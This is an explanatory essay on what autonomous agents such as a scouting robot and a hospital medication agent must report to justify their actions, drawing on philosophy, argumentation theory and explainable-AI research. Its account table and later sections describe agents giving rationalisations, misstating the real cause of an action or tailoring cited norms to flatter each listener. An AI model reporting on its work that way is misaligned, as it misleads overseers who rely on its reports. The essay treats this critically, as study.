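# What an autonomous agent must say to justify its actions to the people it acts for

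## What it means for an agent to justify what it did

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Examples include self-driving cars, survey drones and software that runs a hospital's medication schedule. People hand work to such systems because they cannot, or would rather not, make every choice themselves, so they often learn what the system did only afterwards. When someone then asks why, the agent's reply is an account of its action. An explanation is an account of what led the agent to act. A justification is an account of why the action was right, or at least permissible, under the norms that apply, which may be laws, orders, customs or moral rules. People often confuse the two, partly because "Why did you do that?" can be a request for either.

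An agent is semi-autonomous when a person limits its freedom to act by setting its task, approving some of its actions or keeping the power to step in. These limits can change during a job. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe agents that hand decisions over to human users in key situations, and they consider whether and when to do so the fundamental research problem in adjustable autonomy.

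People usually describe supervision by the supervisor's place in a loop. A human in the loop must decide before the action takes effect, while a human on the loop only watches and can intervene. If the supervisor looks away, the action goes ahead only when the human is on the loop. American weapons policy uses the same idea. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", if it engages only targets that a human operator has selected. This category includes some fire-and-forget guided missiles. A weapon is human-supervised, or "on the loop", if operators can monitor and halt an engagement, and fully autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further intervention. Outside weapons policy, people use "semi-autonomous" more loosely, including for agents with a person only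 on the loop. The vocabulary is unsettled even within the policy debate, and Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Where the demand for reasons comes from

A physician who wonders why a colleague changed a prescription may have seen him read the chart, or can guess because she has made the same choice herself. An agent makes its choices inside software, often with no one present. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) focuses on agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no interaction and describe their decisions afterwards. Its example is a robot that plans and carries out a military mission, then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. Langley and colleagues think this is far harder than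 explaining single choices as they arise, as a recommender system does. The supervisor may ask about connected decisions made over several hours.

Not knowing why an agent acted matters more when its actions can cause harm. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but nobody can undo a shot or a stroke. An explanation given afterwards does not repair the harm, but it is most of what people have to go on when they decide whether to use the same agent again.

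The person an agent acts for has to face the inquiry. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act of 2026*, that would require the Secretary of Defense to identify a commander as accountable for each engagement, or class of engagements, involving a weapon that uses AI to pick targets or recommend force. The commander would be accountable "regardless of the degree to which artificial intelligence contributed". The bill would also require these weapons to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after the engagement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly, who had the same worry about authority over lethal force, added a provision to the annual defence bill. The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous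 Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) described the deadlines its planners received in December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. An officer named under a law like Schiff's would be accountable for decisions she did not make, and she could defend them only if someone or something could tell her what was decided and why.

### Two cases

Langley and colleagues briefly mention an autonomous military robot that has abandoned a high-priority goal to pursue another, and whose commander may ask it to justify this. In one possible version of the case, a captain sends an unarmed tracked robot ahead to watch a road crossing that a supply convoy has to pass at 16:00. She marks the task as high priority but lets the robot choose its route. Hills cut the radio link after twenty minutes. At 15:10 the robot's cameras pick up a soldier from the captain's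 side, lying by the track and bleeding heavily from the leg. The robot lifts him onto its cargo deck and carries him two kilometres back to the aid post, leaving the crossing unwatched. The captain learns of this at 15:40, holds the convoy for three hours, and then has to tell her superior why it is late.

She set the robot's task, but once the link failed she was not even on the loop. Weapons rules are little help to her. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to unarmed platforms, and Schiff's bill deals with lost communications only by barring a weapon from selecting and engaging new targets on its own. The robot's problem is also older. *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), a paper on mixed teams of people and robots, describes a robot that must compare following its leader's instructions with achieving the larger goals those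 instructions serve, and then make a decision that suits the team and that the leader can accept.

In the second case, an agent manages the medication schedule on a surgical ward. A 71-year-old woman recovering from a hip replacement is taking a blood thinner, which makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. Her next dose is due at 20:00. At 19:40 the laboratory reports that her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has dropped sharply since the morning, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. The agent withholds the dose and posts a notice on the nurse's screen. Hospital policy lets it hold a dose without approval, and the nurse can override the hold, so she is on the loop. She is busy with an emergency and opens the notice at 23:00. The physician in charge hears about it the next morning. The hold may have saved the patient's life if she is bleeding, but if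 she is not, it has raised her risk of a clot in the lung without any benefit.

### Four kinds of account

A hypothetical case from *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) helps clarify what the robot and the hospital agent might report. A man drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and even drives on a sidewalk, though he takes care not to hit other cars or lose control on turns. He later explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, and that reaching the hospital quickly mattered more than courtesy or traffic law.

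Besides explaining or justifying, someone in his position might offer an excuse, which admits that the action was wrong but denies or reduces the blame for it. He might also offer a rationalisation, a plausible account that does not report what actually produced the action. The same distinctions apply to the two agents. The facts differ slightly from row to row below, so the rows cannot all be true of one event.

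| Account | Scouting robot | Hospital agent | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The detector marked a wounded soldier, and the planner scored carrying him above watching the crossing. | Haemoglobin fell past the limit at which the agent holds blood thinners. | He believed his friend was dying. |
| Justification | The soldier would have bled to death, the convoy could wait, and saving life outranks scouting. | With signs of bleeding, another dose risked more than a few hours' delay, and policy permits a hold. | Saving a life takes precedence over traffic law, and he took care to hit nobody. |
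| Excuse | Leaving was wrong, but mud on the lens made a resting soldier look wounded. | Holding the dose was wrong, but the laboratory had filed another patient's result under her name. | Running the light was wrong, but he panicked and did not see it. |
| Rationalisation | A navigation fault turned the robot back and it met the soldier on the way; its report gives the casualty as the reason for turning. | A software error dropped the dose from the schedule; the notice cites the haemoglobin. | He always drives like that; he cites the friend. |

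Philosophers separate explanation from justification by distinguishing two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls a reason for which somebody acts a motivating reason, and a reason that counts in favour of acting a normative reason. One fact can be both. A finance minister may introduce a tax on sugary drinks because it will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to introduce it. A corrupt minister may introduce the same tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in child obesity still counts in favour of the tax, but it isn't why she introduced it. Similarly, in the bottom row of the table, the soldier's wound counted in favour of turning back but played no part in making the robot turn.

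Motivating and normative reasons can also differ when an agent has the facts wrong. In an example from Derek Parfit, someone jumps into a canal because of a false belief. The belief gives him a motivating reason to jump, but he only thinks he has a normative one. If he also fails to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about it.

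### A perfect explanation that justifies nothing

If an armed sentry robot at a checkpoint fires at a man walking towards it, it might report, in effect, "I shot because the classifier scored him 0.93 for hostility." If the report also gives the firing threshold, 0.90, and nothing else affected the decision, it explains the shot about as well as any report could, since the robot would not have fired at a score of 0.89. But it does not justify the shot, because it does not establish whether the man was a combatant, whether the rules of engagement let a sentry fire on the basis of a score, or whether a shouted warning would have been enough. Even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, seven of every hundred people who score 0.93 are not hostile, and a justification would have to begin by addressing that error rate.

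The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of Othello shows what has gone wrong. Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but he deliberates about what Desdemona has done, and hardly at all about his own beliefs. People offer facts about the world, or supposed facts, as their reasons, and others can then check them. A classifier score is a fact about the shooter, just as Othello's believing is a fact about Othello. It gives the officer reading the report nothing about the man at the checkpoint that she could confirm or dispute.

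An act can also be justifiable when the agent cannot say why it acted. Suppose the hospital agent used a neural network trained on many thousands of past admissions instead of rules, and withheld the same dose on the same evening. When the physician asks why, the network can return only a number. But the haemoglobin had fallen and the patient was bleeding into the hip, so anyone who can read a chart could easily defend withholding the dose. The physician can supply that justification herself, but she cannot be sure that the network responded to the bleeding rather than to the hour or the bed number. A good case for withholding last night's dose therefore gives her little reason to trust the network's decision tonight.

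Researchers on explainable AI often use "justification" in a way that hides this difficulty. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) says that a justification explains why a decision is good but doesn't necessarily aim to explain how the system reached it. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, require no connection between a justification and the system's logic, so even an opaque system can produce one, for instance by persuasive argument. Under that usage, every rationalisation in the table could count as a justification. Langley, however, considers an account reasonable only if it gives genuine insight into why the agent acted. His usage is safer for anyone who must answer for the agent's future decisions as well as its past ones, though whether a rationalisation can ever be good enough is a separate dispute.

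### Justification and excuse

The philosopher J. L. Austin (1961), in *A Plea for Excuses*, gave the standard account of how justifications differ from excuses. Someone accused of doing something bad justifies it when he admits that he did it but argues that it was right, sensible or at least permissible in the circumstances. He makes an excuse when he grants that it was not a good thing to do but objects that it is unfair to say baldly that he did it, since somebody nudged him or it was partly an accident. If you drop the tea-tray, Austin counts the plea that an emotional storm was about to break out as a justification, and the plea that there was a wasp as an excuse. A man who objects to the word "murdered" may likewise reply that the killing was done in battle, which justifies it, or that it was accidental if reckless, which excuses it.

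Austin had no doubt that justification and excuse were distinct in principle, but he thought people used the terms carelessly in everyday speech. His hard case is provocation. Someone who hits back after an insult and pleads provocation may mean that the insult roused an impulse he could not control, or that it entitled him to retaliate. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, observes that both defences clear a person of blame, unlike diplomatic immunity, but that it has still proved hard to agree on how they differ.

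For machines, the hardest cases to classify are those in which the agent acted on bad information. The table lists the mislabelled blood test as an excuse, but some philosophers would call it a justification. They disagree about whether facts the agent could not have known affect what it ought to have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Judith Thomson in which you come home and flip a light switch, and by an extraordinary coincidence this burns your neighbour badly. Thomson accepts that you ought not to have flipped it. Many people find that hard to accept, and "perspectivists" hold that a fact affects what you ought to do only if you know it, could know it, or reasonably believe it. On Thomson's view, the hospital agent did the wrong thing but has an excellent excuse. Perspectivists would say it did the right thing, and that the laboratory's mistake is part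 of its justification. Other philosophers accept both verdicts but use them for different purposes. Advice and deliberation aim at what one ought to do given all the facts, while what one ought to do given one's information matters more for blame. That seems the most useful position for the physician, who needs to know both that the patient should have had the dose and that the agent properly handled the result it received.

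Whether the captain accepts a justification or an excuse affects what she does next. If she accepts that leaving the crossing was justified, she leaves the robot's priorities alone and expects it to do the same the next time it meets a casualty. If she accepts an excuse, she has something to repair, such as a lens, a laboratory procedure or a threshold. Machines also do not fit one part of Austin's scheme. A person who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it and denies that it was bad. The robot can transmit the denial, but it is doubtful that it can accept responsibility, so the captain has to. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly accept it.

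### Langley's three kinds of agency

Langley defined the idea of a self-justifying machine in terms that researchers could build towards. A system has explainable agency if it can give its reasons for what it did when asked. It has normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as it can. It has justified agency if it "follows society's norms" and also explains its actions by referring to them. The norms include formal laws and military orders as well as informal customs and moral tenets. Langley wants a self-driving car, for example, to move over for faster traffic as well as stop at red lights.

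An agent can have explainable agency without normative agency, or the reverse. Suppose a scouting robot drives past the wounded soldier and later reports, accurately and in full, that none of its goals concerned casualties. It has explainable agency but falls badly short on norms. A neural network that behaves impeccably on the ward but can't report why it acted as it did has only normative agency. Justified agency requires both abilities, and Langley conjectures that it requires nothing more.

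Langley argues that an agent that "follows society's norms" must sometimes violate one norm for the sake of another, because norms conflict. His example is a driver who breaks half a dozen of them on the way to the hospital. The driver's defence consists almost entirely of norms: the laws and customs he set aside, and the idea that saving a life comes before nearly everything else. His only personal goals, such as not crashing, serve that aim. The captain's robot faces a similar conflict between an order and the duty to help a wounded comrade.

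Langley's definition is incomplete because it describes a general ability of the agent, whereas the captain wants to know about its actions on one particular afternoon. A robot that meets the definition could still weigh the norms badly, or weigh them well but rely on an unclear picture, and in either case give a flawless explanation in terms of norms. Langley looks forward to self-driving cars that defend themselves in civil suits and military robots that win courts martial. The image is apt in one respect, because a court judges whether a defence is good and can rule against even a fluent defendant.

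### When no account is needed

An agent does not have to justify everything it does. Rosenfeld and Richardson classify human-agent systems by whether explanation is not helpful, beneficial or critical. They see no need for explanation when a person fully controls the machine, as with a teleoperated robot, because the machine is only an extension of its operator. If the captain's sergeant had steered the robot to the casualty by joystick, the captain would question the sergeant. They also see no need when the agent has full control, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious. They adopt two more exemptions from earlier work, for decisions whose failure has no significant consequences and for decisions that everybody already accepts and trusts.

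At the other end, explanation is critical when users will not accept the system without it. Rosenfeld and Richardson's examples are search and rescue and medical diagnosis, where the agent supports a life-or-death task and a person makes the final decision. The agent must explain its suggestion before anyone acts on it, because the person uses the explanation to accept or reject the suggestion. Systems in between these extremes would work just as well without explanations but benefit from having them.

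This fits ordinary experience reasonably well. Miller found in the psychological literature that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, and if the hospital agent gives the 20:00 dose as prescribed, nobody on the ward will ask why. But the scale mostly measures what the immediate user needs to work well with the system. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat explanations for lawyers and regulators as a secondary requirement that isn't critical to the agent's performance. For the captain explaining a late convoy, or the physician facing a patient's family, the requirement is primary. The exemption for an agent in full control is the weakest of the four, because the captain's robot was in full control throughout the episode she now has to explain, and its reason was far from obvious to her.

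Another weakness of the exemption for trusted decisions is that a decision trusted at the time may be questioned later. Suppose the agent gives the scheduled 20:00 dose, the nurse does not question it, and at dawn the patient bleeds. The physician now wants to know why the agent did not withhold the drug when it could have, and whether it had seen the haemoglobin result. She can get an account only if the agent kept a decision record, a log made at the time of what it observed, considered, was permitted to do and did, even for doses that seemed to need no explaining.

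## What a justification must contain

The physician reviewing last night's withheld dose could ask the agent hundreds of questions, but most of the answers would not help her defend the decision. A justification should include any information needed to answer a reasonable challenge to the action. Researchers in argumentation, the study of how people support and attack claims, have already worked out most of these challenges.

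### The form of an argument for acting

*Computational Representation of Practical Argument* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) uses an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny to show how reasoning about actions differs from reasoning about facts. A man has to be in London at 4.15. The 2.30 train gets there at 4.15, so he decides to catch it. Both premises can be true and the decision still be bad. He may have a better way of getting there, the journey may keep him from something he wants more, or it may have side effects bad enough to make him drop the goal. An argument for an action therefore creates only a presumption in its favour, which lasts until somebody asks a question the proposer can't answer. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton had already paired a simple argument of this kind (the agent has a goal, the action achieves it, so the agent ought to act) with four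 such "critical questions".

Atkinson and colleagues thought that Walton's "goal" ran several things together. Suppose a man in Liverpool wants to say goodbye to a friend who is about to leave London for Australia. He may say that he is catching the 1.30 train to be in London by 4.30, or to see his friend, or because friendship requires it. His choice of reason changes what counts as an alternative. If he needs to be in London, he could drive there. If he needs to see his friend, he could go straight to Heathrow. If he is doing it for friendship, a telephone call and an apology may be enough. The revised scheme keeps these apart, and an argument for doing action A depends on four statements:

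1. The circumstances R hold.
2. Doing A in R leads to a new state of affairs S, written apply(A, R, S).
3. The goal G is true in S, written S ⊨ G.
4. G promotes the value V, written value(G) = ⟨V, +⟩.

For the captain's robot, the circumstances (R) are a soldier bleeding by the track and a dead radio link, and the action (A) is carrying him back. The result (S) is that the soldier is at the aid post and the crossing is unwatched, the goal (G) is that he gets treatment in time, and the value (V) is human life. On the ward, R is a sharp fall in haemoglobin in a patient on a blood thinner, and A is withholding the 20:00 dose. S is less of the drug in her blood overnight, G is that any bleeding gets no worse, and V is her safety. Atkinson and colleagues see no need to separate deciding on a future action from justifying a past one, so the captain can justify the robot's action to her superior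 in the same form that its planner might have used to choose it.

### The questions a challenger can ask

Atkinson and colleagues expand Walton's four critical questions to sixteen by asking how each part of the scheme could fail. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's later chapter *Value-based Argumentation* lists a seventeenth, about what other people might do in the meantime. The table groups all seventeen, with examples from the two cases.

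| Doubts about | Critical questions | Put to the robot | Put to the ward agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Are the circumstances as described? Are they even possible? | Was he wounded, or resting? | Was the blood sample hers? |
| The predicted effects | Is the action possible? Will it have the stated consequences, and are they possible? Will they achieve the goal, and can anything achieve it? Could others act so that things turn out differently? | Could he survive two kilometres on a cargo deck? | Does skipping one dose do anything for a bleed by morning? |
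| The alternatives | Could another action produce the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does this one rule out an action that would promote a different value? | Why not drive back into radio range and call a medic? | Why not page the physician first? |
| The values | Does the goal promote the value, and is the value a legitimate one? Does the action have side effects that damage this value or another? Does it promote another value as well? | Did leaving put the convoy's crews in danger? | Did the hold expose her to a clot? |

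Someone who asks the last question in the table agrees with the action, but possibly for a reason that would not apply to the next case. The captain may agree that the robot should have moved the soldier only because a man lying by the track would have given away the convoy's route. That reason would not apply to a casualty lying far from any route.

Challenges also differ in what would settle them. Atkinson and colleagues separate disputes about what is true, which people can settle by investigating or asking an authority, from disputes about what is best, which depend on whose preferences count. They want the factual disputes settled first. Government advisers usually establish the facts, and ministers then choose based on their values. In court, a jury makes the final decision on the facts and a judge on how to interpret the law. A smaller class of disputes is about language. The captain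 and her superior could watch the same footage and still disagree about whether a man who can crawl is a "casualty" under their orders. The argumentation theorists Macagno and Walton say this prior step of classifying the circumstances is one of the things Walton's original scheme left out.

Atkinson and colleagues describe a medical example in which three software agents, Jay, Kay and El, discuss a patient at risk of blood clots. Kay proposes doing nothing, which is cheap, on the assumption that the patient's platelets are not especially sticky. Jay has information that they are, which defeats Kay's argument, and proposes aspirin. Kay objects that the patient has a history of gastritis, so aspirin could lead to an ulcer, assuming that no drug to reduce stomach acid is available. El has information that one is. Both of Kay's arguments fail because of an assumption that another agent could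 have corrected, and neither failure involves values. This is a good reason for an account to mark which facts the agent observed and which it assumed.

### Seven elements

The critical questions, with some additions, lead to a list of what a justification has to report:

- the facts the agent relied on, and their sources
- the goal, and who set it
- the norms that applied, and which one gave way
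- the alternatives the agent rejected
- the harms it foresaw, and how uncertain it was
- its authority to act
- what would have changed the decision

The list here adds authority to the scheme, because the scheme's seventeen questions let a challenger ask whether an action was possible, but not whether the agent was entitled to take it. That omission is reasonable for equals deciding what to do together, but serious for a machine under orders. The list also adds uncertainty, because the scheme treats each of its four statements as simply true or false. To check whether the list is too long, one can remove each element from the two cases and see whether that leaves a challenge nobody can answer.

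If the hospital agent cites no sources, it reports only that haemoglobin fell. The physician cannot tell whether the laboratory measured the drop or the agent projected it from an earlier trend, so she cannot answer a colleague who suspects a mislabelled tube. Similarly, the captain cannot answer a superior who thinks the soldier was only resting. If the account cites the camera and the time, someone can retrieve the footage.

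If a justification leaves out who set the goal, it is hard to know where to direct a complaint. The army might have written "Get casualties to the aid post" into every robot, the captain might have added it that morning, or the planner might have derived it from a more general goal. Atkinson and colleagues point out that a typical agent has a fixed library of plans and a fixed way of ranking its goals, and that the designer takes responsibility for both. A complaint about a wrong ranking may therefore belong with the designer rather than the captain.

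The norms are the easiest element to leave out without anyone noticing. "A soldier was bleeding to death, so the robot carried him to the aid post" is true, but it omits that the robot disobeyed an order. According to Langley, the simplest justifications treat norms as hard constraints that left the agent no choice, while better ones explain the trade-off when norms conflict. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026), a short outline of a doctoral project, makes a similar point about goals. A self-driving car that is about to change lanes brakes hard when another car cuts in. Existing methods assume that an agent pursues one goal, or pick out the most probable one, and would report that the car stopped to avoid a collision. Montese wants them to report that the car was trying to change lanes and stay safe, treated these goals as compatible, and put safety first when it detected the other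 vehicle.

Montese places this answer near the top of a ladder of why-questions. People can ask why the agent chose an action, then why it was following the plan that included the action, and then why it gave priority to the desire behind the plan. A justification has to answer that last question and also defend the priorities themselves, because the car's priorities explain why it braked but don't show that they are the right ones. Montese also says that her group's earlier measure of intention could not separate how much an agent wanted an outcome from how feasible the outcome was. The captain needs that distinction to know whether she can dispute the robot's priorities. If the robot left because a life came first, it set aside an order for a more important norm. But if it left because it could no longer reach the crossing by 16:00, it set aside no norm, and she has no priorities to argue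 about.

It also matters whether the captain's robot set the order aside because of priority or weight. *Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) describes a robot whose objectives have both. That robot will accept any number of violations of a lower-priority objective to avoid one violation of a higher-priority one. Among objectives of equal priority, it compares weights, and prefers kᵢ violations of objective i to kⱼ violations of objective j exactly when kᵢwᵢ < kⱼwⱼ. If saving a life has higher priority than scouting, the captain's robot would have left the crossing however long that delayed the convoy. If the two have equal priority and saving a life only has more weight, a long enough delay would have kept the robot there.

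The physician's most natural complaint is that the agent should have paged her. Unless the agent reports the alternatives it rejected, she cannot tell whether it decided against paging her or had no way to do so, and the two problems call for different repairs. Langley and colleagues want agents to state the options they considered, why they chose one over the others, and what they expected from each. Even a full list will include only options the designer gave the agent. If nobody thought of having the robot talk the soldier through tying his own belt around his thigh, that option will not be on the list.

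Suppose the notice on the nurse's screen mentions the suspected bleeding but not the risk of a clot. If the patient has a clot in her lung the next day, her family will ask whether anyone foresaw it, and the physician will not know. If the robot omits the harm it foresaw, it hides the best objection to what it did. It was watching the crossing to protect the people in the convoy, and leaving might have led to more deaths than it prevented, so protecting human life was a reason to stay as well as a reason to leave. The robot can meet this objection only if its planner predicted that the captain would hold the convoy when no report came. Predictions about other people's behaviour are the subject of the seventeenth question.

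Arnold and colleagues describe an incident near Los Angeles in which a patrol robot gave no account of its authority. A bystander at a fight on a public boardwalk pressed the robot's buttons, hoping to reach the police. The robot, whose job was to advise people not to litter, continued on its route. Arnold and colleagues suggest that it could have stated its role and the rules it followed, and explained that only an authorised city official could redirect it. On the ward, a pharmacist may agree that the hold was medically sensible and still ask what allows software to withhold a drug that a physician prescribed. Answering that question requires citing the hospital's policy on holds, because evidence about haemoglobin does not establish the software's authority.

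The agent must say what would have changed its decision. Otherwise, the captain cannot tell whether the robot would leave its post again for a sprained ankle. This information also helps check the rest of the account. If the robot would have left for a sprained ankle, it was not really acting on the principle that saving life comes before scouting, whatever norms it cites. For the nurse, this is the most practical part of the account, because if a normal result on a repeat test would have led the agent to give the dose, she knows which test to order.

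### One complete justification

Assume that the captain's unit has standing orders that cover casualties and lost communications. The robot could then have filed this report, in 82 words:

> I abandoned the crossing watch at 15:12 to carry a wounded soldier to the aid post. My camera showed heavy bleeding from the soldier's leg, and death within the hour was likely. The captain had ordered the watch, but standing orders put saving life above reconnaissance and permit a change of task when the radio is dead. Two calls had failed, and I had no tourniquet aboard. The expected harm is a late convoy, assuming the captain holds it when no report arrives. If the soldier had been able to walk, I would have continued the watch.

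All seven elements are there, though some lack detail. The report cites the camera as evidence of the bleeding but gives no source for the estimate that he would die within the hour, and a sceptical superior would probably question that first. "Likely" is also vague. With this report, the captain can still check the radio log and the standing orders, ask a medic about the wound, and decide whether the robot was right to assume that she would hold the convoy.

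If the planner never consulted the standing orders, the report should leave out the sentence about them, even if the orders support what the robot did. Arnold and colleagues argue that citing a norm that does not guide a robot's decisions is "crass and manipulative". They are wary of the word "justification" because they fear that people will use the language of justification to rationalise whatever a robot did.

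### Whose norms count

The standing orders belong to the army. The captain may think them badly written, and the convoy's crews may never have read them. Can a justification cite a norm that its listener does not accept? Reuben Binns takes up a version of this problem in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), which is about organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about people. Such an organisation owes those people a justification, which has to appeal to broader principles about what counts as good evidence and what is fair. The two sides may disagree about either. Binns answers with the idea of public reason in political philosophy, best known from the work of John Rawls, which holds that those who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. Showing that a decision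 follows from the organisation's own principles is therefore not enough to justify it.

People disagree about norms even when they are perfectly reasonable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take this view from the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and John Searle. Searle argues that rational agents with perfect information would still disagree, because they have different values and interests. The US Supreme Court offers some evidence. Its judges share a legal training and read the same record, yet they split five to four in almost a fifth of cases between 2000 and 2018.

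Atkinson and Bench-Capon build the disagreement into their formal model. Each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values in its own way. An attack defeats an argument for a given audience unless that audience ranks the argument's value above the attack's. Sarah may be unable to afford a holiday if she buys a new car, but this defeats the case for the car only if she ranks the holiday at least as high. An argument is objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. The argument for carrying the soldier promotes life and conflicts with the argument for obeying the order to watch the crossing, which promotes discipline. An audience that ranks life first accepts the rescue, and one that ranks discipline first accepts the watch, so both arguments are only subjectively acceptable.

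Binns's account of public reason requires agreement only among reasonable people, rather than objective acceptability, which hardly any difficult decision could achieve. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model also allows the set of audiences to be restricted. If no reasonable audience would let a soldier bleed to death for the sake of discipline, the rescue is acceptable to all the remaining audiences. The dispute is then about which rankings of values are reasonable, and neither the model nor the ideal of public reason settles that for hard cases. Even if the captain and the robot's designers both put life first, they could still disagree about whether leaving the crossing promoted it. *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) extends the earlier scheme to record differences of this kind.

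Binns's requirement seems right for people outside the institution but too strong for those inside it. An army or a hospital has already ranked many of its norms so that its members do not have to debate them on every shift. The captain can accept a justification that cites standing orders she would have written differently, as long as they bind her and she can look them up. Outsiders have not committed themselves to the institution's norms. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that waited for the crossing signal in front of a kerb ramp and trapped a student in a wheelchair in the street. The robot was waiting where its designers intended. Telling her so would have explained its behaviour without justifying it, because she had no reason to accept a rule that left her in traffic. The company promised to change the robot's mapping.

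Fitting norms to the listener is also risky. Atkinson and Bench-Capon observe that the person being persuaded determines how values are ranked, so a persuader may have to drop the argument that convinced him and find one that will convince his listener. That may be fine when two people are arguing about where to go on holiday. But an agent that did the same would cite discipline to a colonel and compassion to a chaplain, and at least one of them would hear a rationalisation instead of the agent's actual reason. The agent can reasonably emphasise whichever of its actual reasons the listener cares about most, but it should not supply new ones.

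### How much to say

The robot made thousands of small decisions that afternoon, and an account covering each one under seven headings would be useless. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things, and drew four main findings for designers of AI. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, though they often leave the other thing (Miller calls it the foil) unspoken. They expect an explanation to give one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones they select. They are more satisfied by causes than by probabilities. And they treat explaining as a social exchange, in which the explainer allows for what the listener already believes.

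A justification can be shortened mostly by addressing only the foil, the alternative the listener has in mind. If the captain asks why the robot carried the soldier instead of keeping watch, it can cite the norms and the expected harm to the convoy. If she asks why it did not call a medic, it can say that the radio was dead. If she asks why it did not treat him where he lay, it can say that it had no tourniquet. Each answer takes one sentence, but none would satisfy someone with a different foil in mind. When the robot has to report before anyone asks a question, the best guess is usually that people will compare what it did with what it was told to do.

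Selecting reasons is riskier in a justification than in the everyday explanations that Miller studied, because an agent that may pick one or two reasons can pick the flattering ones. The nurse can ask for the laboratory's reference number if she wants it, but she may not think to ask about the risk of a clot if nobody tells her that the hold raises it. The agent should therefore volunteer the harm it foresaw and the norm it set aside, and can provide most of the rest on request.

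Miller writes that truth and likelihood matter, but that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it. His finding about probabilities is therefore compatible with reporting uncertainty. Suppose that one in three patients with a fall like this turns out to be bleeding. From that figure alone, the physician learns little about her own patient. It helps more once she knows that the fall may come from bleeding into the new hip, because she needs it to weigh that chance against the chance of a clot. Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to people, not from experiments on which contents persuade users of an agent.

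*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that run on language models, holds that users keep facing three questions: why they got a result, how the agent arrived at it, and what it means for them. Because the paper surveys research and did not study users, this list is best taken as an informed guess about what they ask. The first two questions fit the seven elements well enough. The third has no counterpart among the critical questions, since someone who asks what a decision means for her is not challenging it. Yet the nurse most needs that answer at 23:00, when her patient is three hours past a dose that protects against clots and somebody has to decide what happens next. A notice that gave her this information last could fail her even if its justification were flawless.

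Raza and colleagues also propose a standard record, the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the plan with the alternatives the agent rejected, references to its evidence, and the inputs and outputs of every tool it used, such as a database search. It also lists any safety rules that applied and includes timestamped digital signatures. The packet covers facts and alternatives thoroughly, but it has no entry for the harms the agent foresaw or for what would have changed its decision, so a hospital that adopted it would have to add both. Their suggestion that one record can supply a plain summary for users, full traces for developers, and signed evidence for auditors is more useful here. They point out that a technically complete trace may not help a user who wants to contest the outcome.

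Langley thinks an agent's answer should include only as much detail as it needs to convey the reasons for a decision. That is sensible, but it leaves open how an agent would know how much detail is enough. The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a catalogue of open research problems, suggests that it might be enough to give the main factors in a decision and what would have had to be different to change it. It also proposes that agents record and report more when risk or uncertainty is high. The length of the first report matters less if people can ask the agent for more detail, provided that the agent logged it.

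The proposal to report more when the risk is high runs into the problem of time, which Arnold and colleagues raise. Someone in a hospital room cannot wait for an audit of the system. Risk is often highest when people are busiest, so an agent that wrote longer notices as the danger grew would send the longest ones to the people with the least time to read them. It makes more sense for the agent to use the risk to decide how much to record and how prominently to display the harms, and the reader's available time to decide how long the notice is. A nurse during an emergency might get "Blood thinner held since 20:00, possible bleed. Clot risk rising. Repeat blood test or override." The physician has a few minutes the next morning, enough for an account as long as the robot's. A pharmacist who suspects that the agent withholds too many doses will want the full record of every hold that month.

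## How an agent builds an account from its own decisions

The robot could report two failed radio calls and a missing tourniquet only because it had recorded both. If its planner had scored the options, picked the best and deleted the rest, the robot could not have recovered the rejected options when questioned that evening. Langley divides producing an account into four steps, and an agent has to complete two of them before anyone questions it.

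### From a decision to an answer

An agent has to generate its reasons while it is deciding. It evaluates alternatives and selects one, both when it makes a plan and when it carries the plan out, and it keeps a trace of each comparison. The captain's robot, for example, has to include "drive back into radio range and call a medic" among its options and give it a score. The agent then stores the trace in an episodic memory, a memory of particular events, with an index that suits later questions. A robot that files everything by time can easily report what it did at 15:12, but it would have to search the whole afternoon to report whether it ever considered calling a medic.

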